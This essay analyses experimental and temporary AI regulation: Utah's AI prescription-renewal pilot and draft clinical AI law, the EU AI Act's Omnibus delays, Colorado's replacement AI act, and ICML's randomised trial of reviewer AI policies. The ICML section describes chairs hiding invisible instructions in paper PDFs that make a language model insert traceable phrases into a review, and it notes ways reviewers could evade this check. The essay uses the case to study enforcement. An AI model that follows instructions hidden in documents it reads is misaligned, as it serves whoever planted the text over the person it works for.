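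A fair test would compare the AI with ordinary renewals, which are also imperfect. Clinicians often renew prescriptions without talking to the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers this comparison when it examines whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records. It weighs the advantages of those records against the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. But the pilot has no control group of similar patients whose own doctors handle their requests, so its results cannot show whether the AI is safer than the normal process.

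There was even less evidence of benefits. Doctronic had argued that the pilot would save doctors' time and help patients keep taking their medicine, especially in rural areas with few doctors. In its spring update, the office said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had postponed most of those measurements to later phases. The pilot can hardly save doctors much work while they check every decision. It can still help patients by being available at night and in several languages, and the office had heard anecdotes of this.

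### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board advises the state on licensing doctors, but it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Doctronic's proposal had described the pilot as an opportunity for the board to learn and promised to share the results with it.

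The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor still approved every renewal, that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They invited the board to examine the data and comment on future pilots. They also criticised the board for writing the letter outside a public meeting.

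The state had good reason not to suspend phase 1, because patients were at little more risk than with an ordinary telehealth service and stopping would have prevented the state from collecting the evidence needed to settle the dispute. This defence will not work in phase 2, when the medicine can reach patients before a doctor has checked the decision. The board's objection would have been easier to answer if the contract had specified the results required of phase 1.

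The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, raised similar concerns when it wrote to the board in June. It urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

Responsibility for mistakes is also unclear. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for any problems. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its AI. A patient can sue under the contract's terms, but may not know whether to sue the company or a doctor who never saw the case.

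### New pilots and a draft clinical law

Utah expanded the programme in October 2026 with three new pilots that could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). One of them, run by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's pilot because its AI writes initial prescriptions for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

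Results from Doctronic provide little evidence about whether this will be safe, because an AI renewing a prescription mostly has to notice whether something has changed since a clinician chose the drug. An AI writing a first prescription has to make the diagnosis and choose the drug itself. Acne is a fairly safe place to start, although some acne medicines have serious side effects.

Utah seems to have learned something about how to run a pilot. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported that the October programme includes outside evaluators. This addresses the main weakness of Doctronic's early data, which came from the company's own doctors. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported that two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

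On 24 November the office published a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 legislative session, written with Representative Dave Shallenberger. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains its three categories:

- Assistive systems draft notes or suggest diagnoses, but take no clinical action until a licensed clinician decides.
- Directive systems act before a clinician reviews the case, under an approved written protocol.
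- Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

Meaningful review means that a licensed clinician evaluates each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Doctronic's phase 1 meets this definition, but phases 2 and 3 do not. The draft would also hold the company responsible as a healthcare provider and preserve malpractice claims, which would resolve much of the uncertainty Mello described.

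The draft is the best evidence so far that the laboratory can turn pilots into permanent rules. Officials had to decide what counts as a doctor's review and who is responsible for an error to run the Doctronic pilot, and they could work this out before the AI had renewed any prescriptions on its own. They still know little about how often an unsupervised system makes mistakes. The office says the draft is "not set in stone" and has asked for comments.

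### The record of older sunset laws

Legislators have used sunset clauses on a large scale before. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general state sunset law, which scheduled government agencies to close unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. About three dozen states had similar laws within five years. Supporters hoped to get rid of agencies that had outlived their purpose, especially licensing boards that protected the professions they were supposed to regulate.

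Legislatures usually renewed the agencies they reviewed under sunset laws. They closed some, mostly small boards with few defenders, and changed others before renewing them. Reviews took a lot of staff time, and the people who attended hearings were often from the profession that wanted to keep its board. By about 1990, roughly a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Texas is an exception. Its permanent commission and staff have reviewed agencies since the late 1970s, and its legislature has abolished or merged dozens of them.

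The Texas example suggests that a sunset clause works better when someone is assigned to prepare the decision. Utah has such a system, but it does not cover the AI act. The Utah State Legislature's *2026 Interim Sunset Reviews* (2026) lists provisions due to expire between April 2027 and April 2028 and recommends a committee review for about 70 of them. The AI act is on a separate list of 23 provisions that will expire without a required review.

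Legislators can still use the office's annual reports to review the act, but nothing obliges them to read those reports before they vote. They could extend the act again with a bill like SB 332, which changed one date. As with other temporary laws, renewal alone would be weak evidence that the laboratory had worked.

If no bill passes in the 2027 session, the office and its laboratory will close on 1 July. That could end pilots already under way. Doctronic's first 12 months ran out in October 2026, and a 12-month extension would last until October 2027, after the act expires. Its contract allows the office to demand changes if a new law affects the agreement, and the agreement ends if the parties cannot agree on them. The contract does not cover the office closing. A clause letting existing pilots finish would avoid stopping an experiment halfway for reasons unrelated to its results.

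### Federal proposals to suspend state AI laws

Congress could override some of these state decisions. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, so it never became law. A House draft from June 2026 proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

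Both proposals would temporarily halt state regulation of AI, rather than AI itself. The states would regain their powers when the moratorium ended unless Congress acted again. Supporters argue that companies cannot reasonably follow 50 different sets of rules, that small firms would struggle most, and that a state like California can effectively regulate the whole country because developers don't build a separate model for each state. Opponents reply that Congress has not passed its own rules, so a suspension would leave people unprotected. In 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose the ten-year version.

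Opponents also defend the states as places to try out policies before the whole country adopts them. This argument is strong for a pilot like Doctronic's, which covers only Utah residents and which other states can study before they decide. It is weaker for a state law on how companies train their models, because such a law affects users everywhere and leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

The ten-year proposal would have treated Utah's experiments unevenly. Its exception for state laws whose main purpose was to remove obstacles to AI would probably have protected the laboratory's exemptions. The disclosure duty would have been harder to defend because it applies specifically to AI. States could have continued to test relaxing rules for AI, but would have had much less freedom to test new restrictions. The 2026 draft may interfere less with Utah's pilots, since they concern the use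 of AI in medicine and the draft is aimed at AI development.

The length of a suspension matters a great deal because AI changes so quickly. A ten-year suspension starting in 2025 would have lasted until 2035, and by then companies and their customers would have built their habits around whatever the market had produced. A three-year suspension carries less of that risk, but it is still as long as the longest pilot Utah now allows. Congress could use the time better by requiring federal agencies to collect evidence on the harms that the suspended laws were meant to prevent. Without that evidence, the states would regain their powers knowing little more about which rules they need.

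## The EU and Colorado AI Acts: rules changed before they applied

The European Union and Colorado both passed AI laws in 2024 that, unlike Utah's act, have no expiry date. Both laws put their heaviest duties on AI systems that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and gave companies roughly two years to prepare. Lawmakers changed those duties before any company had to comply. Colorado replaced its act in May 2026, less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect. The EU postponed its duties in July 2026, six days before they were due to apply.

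### Ways to change the EU act

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. It bans a few practices and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit. The rest are AI safety components in products, such as medical devices, that the EU already regulates under laws listed in Annex I. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, document how the systems work and make sure people can oversee them.

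Lawmakers made their first big revision while the act was still a bill and fairly easy to change. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a draft in April 2021 that sorted AI systems by purpose. ChatGPT did not fit this scheme, because the same model can suggest a diagnosis, write a poem or fix a program. Lawmakers therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models.

The final act contains several ways to change or refine the rules after adoption.

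| Device | Who controls it | What it can change | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review | Commission | Nothing directly; it covers the high-risk uses and the bans | First report in May 2026 found no need for amendments |
| Four-yearly review | Commission | Nothing directly; it covers broader parts of the act | First report due by August 2028 |
| Delegated acts | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The list of high-risk uses, the computing threshold and some technical requirements | Unclear for the threshold |
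| Codes of practice | The Commission's AI Office, with companies and experts | How companies can show that they comply | Code for general-purpose models issued in 2025 |
| Regulatory sandboxes | National authorities | Nothing directly; they let companies test systems under supervision | Deadline moved to August 2027 |

Article 112 requires the European Commission to assess every year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission missed the first deadline, in August 2025. The Commission sent its *Rapport de la Commission au Parlement européen et au Conseil* (2026) to the Council on 20 May 2026, less than three months before the next review was due.

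According to *The Commission reviewed its AI list* (Smith, 2026), the European Commission found that neither list needed amending yet. It decided to monitor self-help therapy chatbots, and Smith considers this decision the most revealing part of the review because people have died after using such products. The Commission did not examine whether Annex III should cover new areas of life, since it does not have to until August 2028.

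A delegated act is faster because it lets the Commission change specified parts of a law without a new vote on the whole law. It takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. The Commission can use delegated acts to add high-risk uses to Annex III or, under stricter conditions, remove them. This power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects.

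The same power covers the computing threshold for general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", and so needs extra safeguards, if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. The Commission can adjust this number itself, which partly answers Dickinson and Frazier's criticism of fixed thresholds. It is unclear whether the Commission has ever done so, and the amendments of July 2026 did not change the threshold.

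Codes of practice are more flexible still, because the AI Office can update them without legislation. They are voluntary documents that explain how a company can meet the act's general duties. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Artificial Intelligence Annual Review 2025* lists the code for general-purpose models among the guidance published that year. A company that follows a code the Commission considers adequate can rely on it to show compliance, but a code cannot change the act's duties.

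### The Digital Omnibus

The largest change to the act came from ordinary legislation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, rather than from any of these devices. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Negotiators had hoped to agree in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that a dispute over product-safety laws delayed them. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the act.

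The main dates changed as follows.

| Rule | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one sandbox in operation for each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
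| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its recitals that the rules were delayed because technical standards for high-risk systems and the national authorities that would check compliance were both behind schedule. Keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than lawmakers thought justified. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), a less authoritative source, counted only eight national contact points on the official list by March 2026, for 27 member states.

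Standards matter because the act states its requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must be suitably accurate, but the act does not specify an error rate for software that ranks job applicants. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) explains how standards fill this gap. The Commission asked European standards organisations to write standards in ten areas. Once the EU recognises a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the corresponding requirement. Without one, each company has to work out its own method, which the regulator may not accept.

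The missing standards justify some delay, but EU institutions were partly responsible for their absence. If standards are unavailable or inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" that serve the same purpose, but the recitals say these were late too, along with other guidance. The original timetable also left little time for writing standards, which is slow work. Lewis and colleagues add that most of the experts who write the standards come from large multinational companies, so small firms and civil society have little influence over documents that will largely decide what the law means in practice.

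### More time, but little new evidence

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the Omnibus's changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that they only gave the EU more time. People who want stricter rules could make much the same complaint, because the Omnibus postpones the main high-risk duties without settling whether they are the right ones.

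During the delay, the Commission must publish guidelines on high-risk AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027 and a template for monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027. But the Omnibus does not require anyone to measure how often high-risk systems harm people in the meantime, or how much companies that prepare early spend on compliance. The new start dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless lawmakers pass another postponement.

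The delay to the sandboxes is harder to defend. Sandboxes could show which duties are practical before they become compulsory. Under the new timetable, a country can wait until August 2027 to open its first sandbox, four months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin. Few companies could finish a test in that time, and regulators would have little chance to use the results to improve the rules. The AI Office can now also open an EU-wide sandbox, which would help if it started early, but the Omnibus sets no deadline for it.

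The postponement will also have effects after 2027. The act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a model, it can keep selling identical units under this exemption. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but can now stay exempt as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but those for private employers and banks have no such deadline.

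This exemption may matter less for AI than for ordinary products, since companies update AI systems often and a large update could end the exemption. But it gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make the system safer.

Lawmakers did learn from experience in at least one case. From February 2025, companies had to ensure that staff who worked with AI knew enough about it. The Omnibus weakened this to a duty to help staff learn, and the recitals cite evidence that the original version burdened small companies in particular. Some of that evidence came from companies that had to comply, which had an interest in a lighter duty. Still, lawmakers could consult people who had been subject to the rule for more than a year, whereas nobody had yet complied with the high-risk duties.

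The new bans are a better example of quick adaptation. Bertuzzi reported that in March 2026 the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. Members of Parliament and national governments were already pushing to add such a ban to the Omnibus, and the ban took effect in December. Yet in May the Commission concluded in its yearly review, which exists to identify missing bans, that the list needed no amendment. The Commission may have seen no point in recommending a ban that lawmakers were already writing, but lawmakers found the gap without the review.

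### A study of eight EU digital laws

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, has examined how well EU digital laws can adapt. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, summarises a comparison of eight laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. Schrepel read each law for fourteen features, in four groups:

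- Monitoring: whether regulators must collect data on the law's effects, whether they receive it in real time, and whether computers can process it.
- Triggers: whether the law names indicators that should prompt a change, sets a timetable for reviews, and makes reviews compulsory.
- Means of change: whether a change needs full legislation, which powers the Commission has, which parts of the law it can alter, and whether it can both tighten and loosen them.
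- Learning: whether a specific body proposes changes, who may start a revision, whether affected groups have a say, and whether someone must assess the effects first.

About three-quarters of the laws required some data collection, but only the Digital Services Act required real-time monitoring, and only for the largest platforms. Two required machine-readable reports. Six used phrases such as "where appropriate" that let officials avoid making changes. In all eight, only the Commission could start a revision, and national regulators who noticed a problem could do little more than advise the Commission. Schrepel concludes that the EU has built "sensors without reflexes", meaning that the laws collect information but do not ensure that anyone acts on it.

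The AI Act did better than most in some respects. It has yearly reviews for its most sensitive lists, and it created an AI Office, a board of national representatives and an advisory forum that can pass on what they learn. But the Commission does not have to act on their advice. It may propose amendments if technology changes or new risks appear, but it is not required to. Schrepel would let national authorities and other bodies start a review once a measurable threshold is passed, such as a certain number of reported harms. Clear thresholds would also let companies foresee when rules might change, which partly answers the worry that adaptable rules make the law unpredictable.

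Schrepel's study measures what the laws allow, not whether laws with more of these features produce better results. Testing that would have been difficult in 2025, because the newest laws had barely begun to apply and some had not yet reached their first review. The features also differ in importance. A single well-run review could greatly improve a law, while requiring machine-readable data may achieve little if officials have no time to read it.

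The Commission started the revision, as Schrepel's study would predict, and the formal review had little to do with it. But once the Commission had opened the act for amendment, Parliament and national governments could add their own changes, including the new bans. The Omnibus also took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, whereas Schrepel describes full legislation as taking years. Ordinary legislation can therefore be fast when a deadline is close and most governments want a delay, but it may be much slower when a rule needs tightening and no deadline forces a decision.

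### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. It was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). It covered high-risk AI systems that helped decide who got a job, a home, a loan, insurance, health care or a place in education. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent these systems from discriminating, run a risk-management programme, assess the systems' impact every year and inform the people affected.

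Governor Jared Polis had reservations about the Colorado AI Act, and many companies opposed it. It was due to start on 1 February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and moved the start to 30 June 2026. A working group that the governor set up then spent six months negotiating a replacement.

Elon Musk's company xAI added to the pressure on 9 April 2026 by challenging the act in federal court, and the US Department of Justice later intervened. On 27 April, the court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May, with less than two weeks of the session left. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on 14 May.

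The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's case could delay it.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty; existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| Risk-management programme | Required | Dropped |
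| Impact assessment | Every year | Dropped |
| Information for people affected | Required | Kept, with an explanation within 30 days of an unfavourable decision |
| Enforcement | State attorney general | State attorney general, usually after a 60-day chance to correct the violation |

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision about a person. Someone turned down by a company can ask how to correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system and may not simply accept its output. But the company only has to offer this review "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could become a large exception.

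The new act also requires courts hearing discrimination lawsuits under existing law to divide the fault between the company that built the system and the company that used it. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own violations. These rules give companies some reason to check their systems for bias even without a duty to do so. But the 2024 act required them to look for discrimination beforehand, while the new one relies mostly on people discovering it afterwards. A rejected applicant can rarely tell whether a system treats one group worse, because that requires data on many applicants.

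### The evidence behind Colorado's rewrite

Legislators had no results from the 2024 act to consult, because it never applied. No company had been required to follow its risk-management rules, so nobody knew what they would cost or how much discrimination they would prevent. The new act's text contains no findings on either question. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision-making technology* (2026) reports that businesses had criticised the breadth of the original duties, but these criticisms could only be predictions.

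Supporters instead emphasised how the working group had reached its compromise, telling senators that an unusual mix of participants had put in hundreds of hours of work, according to Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026). The hearing record of the Colorado General Assembly (2026) shows that the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and a disability rights coalition spoke in favour. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the rewrite as a gift to industry. But these groups may have accepted a weaker law because they expected nothing better, since the alternative was an act that a court had already blocked and that the governor disliked.

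The new act provides for somewhat more evidence. From January 2028, the attorney general must report every year how many cases the office has brought, how often it gave companies time to correct a violation and how often they failed to correct it. However, the reporting duty is in the same subsection as the 60-day correction period, and that subsection expires on 1 January 2030. Unless legislators change this, there will be only two reports. The second will appear a year before the correction period ends, so neither will show how companies behave without it.

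Preparation may also be rushed. The attorney general must issue rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027, the same day companies must start complying. If the final rules appear close to that date, companies will face a smaller version of the EU's problem with missing standards. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the act would require 40% of one full-time employee's time.

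### Two views of delay

One argument for delay is that it prevents waste. A bank that builds a compliance system before the standards exist may have to rebuild it, and a small company may withdraw a useful product. Early mistakes can also be hard to reverse. In 2026 the EU had neither complete standards nor a full set of national authorities, the kind of situation for which Dickinson and Frazier propose a sunrise clause. Starting on time would have produced uneven enforcement and some poor evidence about the rules.

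The opposing argument is that people can only judge a rule that never applies by predicting its effects, and companies can afford to present their predictions more often and in more detail than job applicants can. Lewis and colleagues argue that the AI Act should serve first as a framework for learning which technical and legal measures work. Regulators can learn some of this from standards work and sandboxes, but they also need to see how companies comply, which complaints people make and which harms continue. Delay postpones that evidence, while employers and lenders still reject people using systems that nobody has had to check.

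Repeated delay can also make companies less prepared. Suppose that preparing early costs a company 100 and rushing at the last minute costs 150 (both figures are invented). If the company expects lawmakers to postpone or repeal the duty with probability *p*, waiting has an expected cost of 150 × (1 − *p*), which is cheaper than preparing early whenever *p* is above one third. After one postponement and a repeal in Colorado, a company could reasonably put the chance that high. If many companies wait, most will be unready when the date arrives, which becomes an argument for another delay.

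The EU had a better reason to postpone its duties than Colorado had to drop them. Missing standards are a temporary and fairly specific problem, and the EU kept most of the high-risk duties for later. Colorado's legislators removed the annual assessments without testing whether a simpler version would have found discrimination at a reasonable cost. They could have started with large employers, or required assessments for a year without penalties. Utah's pilots show that a state can collect evidence on a small scale before it adopts a permanent rule.

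Colorado's correction period is another way to limit the harm from mistakes, because it lets a rule take effect but gives companies a chance to fix violations before they face a penalty. The EU could have done something similar by starting some high-risk duties in 2026 and suspending fines until the standards were ready. Companies would still have borne some of the cost of preparing without standards, but regulators would have seen real documentation and learned which requirements companies could not meet.

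## Academic conferences that test their AI rules

Large computer science conferences can revise their AI rules after a few months of use, and some have tested them in randomised trials. Lawmakers in the EU and Colorado, by contrast, rewrote their rules before anyone had followed them. Computer science conferences publish full papers and are often as prestigious as journals. Researchers submit papers, other researchers review and score them, and area chairs weigh the reviews and recommend a decision. Program chairs run the process and write its rules.

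Those rules normally apply to one edition, so they lapse unless the next year's chairs renew them, as under a one-year sunset clause. Chairs can, however, copy last year's text without rethinking it. Conferences also produce a lot of data quickly. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers in 2026, up from 6,538 in 2023, and decided on them within about three months. Because chairs already match papers with reviewers, they can randomly assign some papers or reviewers to different rules with little extra work. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, which avoids the main weakness of the studies of Stack Overflow's ban.

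### ICML's ban of 2023

ICML's 2023 call for papers prohibited text generated by a language model, except where authors presented it as part of an experiment. Many researchers objected. VentureBeat quoted a doctoral student in Toronto who did not understand a blanket ban on a tool with legitimate uses, such as helping non-native English speakers.

Less than two months after ChatGPT's release, ICML's program chairs explained in *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* that their ban covered only text written entirely by a language model. Authors could still use one to edit their own writing. The chairs did not know whether AI text counted as new work or who owned it, and they had not had time to study its effects on publishing. They planned no automated checks and would investigate only reported papers, using the procedure for plagiarism.

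The chairs promised to study the effects of language models and revisit the decision for later editions. The rule covered a single year, unlike Stack Overflow's ban from the same winter. But the chairs did not specify what they would measure, and without systematic checks they could not learn how many authors obeyed.

By 2026 ICML's chairs were more concerned with the quality and number of papers. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues threatened penalties for low-quality AI-generated papers and for submitting many small variations on one theme. They also planned to offer authors an advanced AI system to comment on their drafts before the deadline. The most contested question was now whether reviewers could use AI.

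### Two policies for reviewers

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. Some senior researchers told the 2026 chairs that such bans were unrealistic, while others warned that authors would lose trust in reviews if reviewers delegated them to AI. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chairs surveyed past reviewers in November 2025. They first offered 1,100 people a choice between limited and broader use of AI. Several of the 150 who replied asked why a complete ban was not an option, so the chairs included one in a second survey, which 74 of 500 people answered. In their role as reviewers, about 40% of the 74 strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred being allowed to use AI.

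The chairs adopted both policies. The strict one barred reviewers from using language models, except incidentally in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The permissive one let them use a model to understand the paper, find related work and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, or suggest questions for the authors.

Authors could require strict reviewing for their paper, but any author who also reviewed then had to be willing to follow the strict policy. ICML announced beforehand that the chairs might assign some policies at random, within these preferences, and would use the results to inform future rules. The chairs would also watch for differences in scores and correct for them if one policy made reviewers harsher.

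The survey predicted demand poorly. About half of the respondents said they would require the strict policy as authors, but authors required it for only 29% of papers. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the strict policy, 34% preferred the permissive one and 50% accepted either. With 74 replies, a result of 40% has a margin of error of about 11 points even if the respondents are typical. People with strong objections to AI may also have been more likely to reply.

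### Hidden instructions in the papers

The chairs enforced the strict policy by hiding instructions in each paper's PDF. A person reading the page would not see them, but a language model given the file would read an instruction to include two particular phrases in its review. The chairs drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by accident. A person also checked every flagged review.

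*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) announced the results in March. The check caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The chairs deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had broken the rule in more than half of their reviews. Authors had to nominate one of their group as a reviewer for each submission, and 398 of the people caught had been nominated this way. The chairs rejected the 497 papers for which these people were the nominated reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. The rejections made the rule hard to ignore, but they also punished co-authors who may not have known about the reviews.

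Stack Exchange's tests had shown how often AI detectors accuse innocent people. ICML's chairs almost eliminated that risk, estimating a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation among all the strict-policy reviews. In exchange, they missed many breaches, because a reviewer could remove the hidden text, rewrite the model's output or use AI without uploading the file. The method was also public for most of the review period.

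*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous July survey in which 22.5% of respondents under the strict policy admitted using a language model. The survey excluded reviewers the chairs had already caught. Those 506 were fewer than 5% of the about 11,000 reviewers under the strict policy. If the respondents were typical of reviewers who weren't caught, the hidden phrases exposed fewer than one in five of the people who broke the rule.

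The permissive policy did no better on this measure, with 36.5% of respondents under it reporting at least one explicitly prohibited use, such as brainstorming criticisms or drafting part of the review. Reviewers blamed heavy workloads and uncertainty about the limits. Allowing some uses of AI therefore didn't make the remaining prohibitions easy to follow. Only 1,486 people answered the survey, and highly rated reviewers were overrepresented, but adjusting for those ratings barely changed the figures.

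### What the ICML trial found

The trial had two parts. In the first, the chairs took the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed either policy and moved a random 10% to strict reviewing. The results were nearly the same in both groups.

| Outcome | Moved to strict reviewing (1,686 papers) | Left under the permissive policy (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
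| Reviewers' confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |
| Area chairs' rating of reviews, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Given the trial's sample sizes, the policies are unlikely to have changed the acceptance rate by more than about three percentage points. But papers under the permissive policy could also go to reviewers who had to follow the strict one, which made the two groups more alike.

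The second part avoided this problem by randomly assigning 1,920 reviewers to one policy or the other. To compare reviews of the same paper, Kim and colleagues looked at 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. Average scores differed by 0.002 points. Permissive-policy reviews were again slightly longer, but this time area chairs did not rate them any higher. In the first part, about half of the difference in ratings disappeared once the researchers allowed for length, so area chairs may simply have been impressed by longer reviews.

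The trial measured the effect of a conference's AI policy, which differs from the effect of using AI, because many reviewers under the strict policy used it anyway and some under the permissive policy did not. Kim and colleagues ran some of the reviews through Pangram, an AI detector, which classed 48% of strict-policy reviews as human-written, compared with 35% of permissive-policy ones. If those figures are right, the strict policy raised the share of human-written reviews by only about 13 percentage points.

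A large effect of AI on individual reviews could therefore be hidden in the average. The trial's margin of error on scores was about 0.07 points. If the policy affected scores only through those 13 reviews in 100, AI could have raised or lowered each of their scores by about 0.07 ÷ 0.13, or half a point, without the trial detecting it. The limit is probably lower, because 91.5% of permissive-policy reviewers in the survey reported some use of AI, against 22.5% of strict-policy ones. With a gap that wide, the trial could have missed an effect of at most about a tenth of a point, although the survey also included reviewers who had chosen their policy.

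The effect of the policy itself is the more useful result for the next chairs, because they control the policy. They have good evidence that switching between these two policies would barely change which papers they accept. They know less about whether reviews would become more accurate, since area chairs rated quality without systematically checking the reviewers' claims. The trial also can't settle whether authors have a right to keep their unpublished papers out of AI systems.

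ICML's reviewers disagree about how to handle a rule that is hard to enforce. Some told Kim and colleagues that any permitted use will gradually expand, so only a full ban is defensible. Others thought that unenforceable limits punish honest reviewers and that chairs should judge a review regardless of how it was written. The evidence somewhat favours the second group, because hundreds of papers lost their place under the strict policy and it had no measurable benefit for decisions. But the policy did give authors who objected to AI a better chance of a human review, which was one of its aims.

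ICML announced its 2026 rules in December 2025, and Kim and colleagues published the trial's results in September 2026, early enough to influence the next edition.

### AI feedback for reviewers at ICLR 2025

Another large machine learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), had already run a randomised trial in late 2024. It tested an AI tool that commented on reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. The tool looked for vague criticisms, questions that the submission already answered and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of an AI model drafted comments, and further copies merged, checked and formatted them. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

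The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. They selected none of the reviews in the first group for feedback, half in the second and all in the third. This gave 22,467 selected reviews and 22,364 controls. Feedback went to 18,946 of the selected reviews. Most of the selected reviews that didn't receive it were already good enough, and in 829 cases the AI's comments failed an automated quality check.

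Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of the controls. The system gave no feedback on selected reviews that needed no improvement, so a fairer comparison includes every review selected for feedback. The 5,031 revised reviews were 22.4% of that group, 13 points above the control rate. Selection for feedback made the average review 14 words longer. Authors' replies to those reviews were 6% longer, and reviewers wrote slightly more in response.

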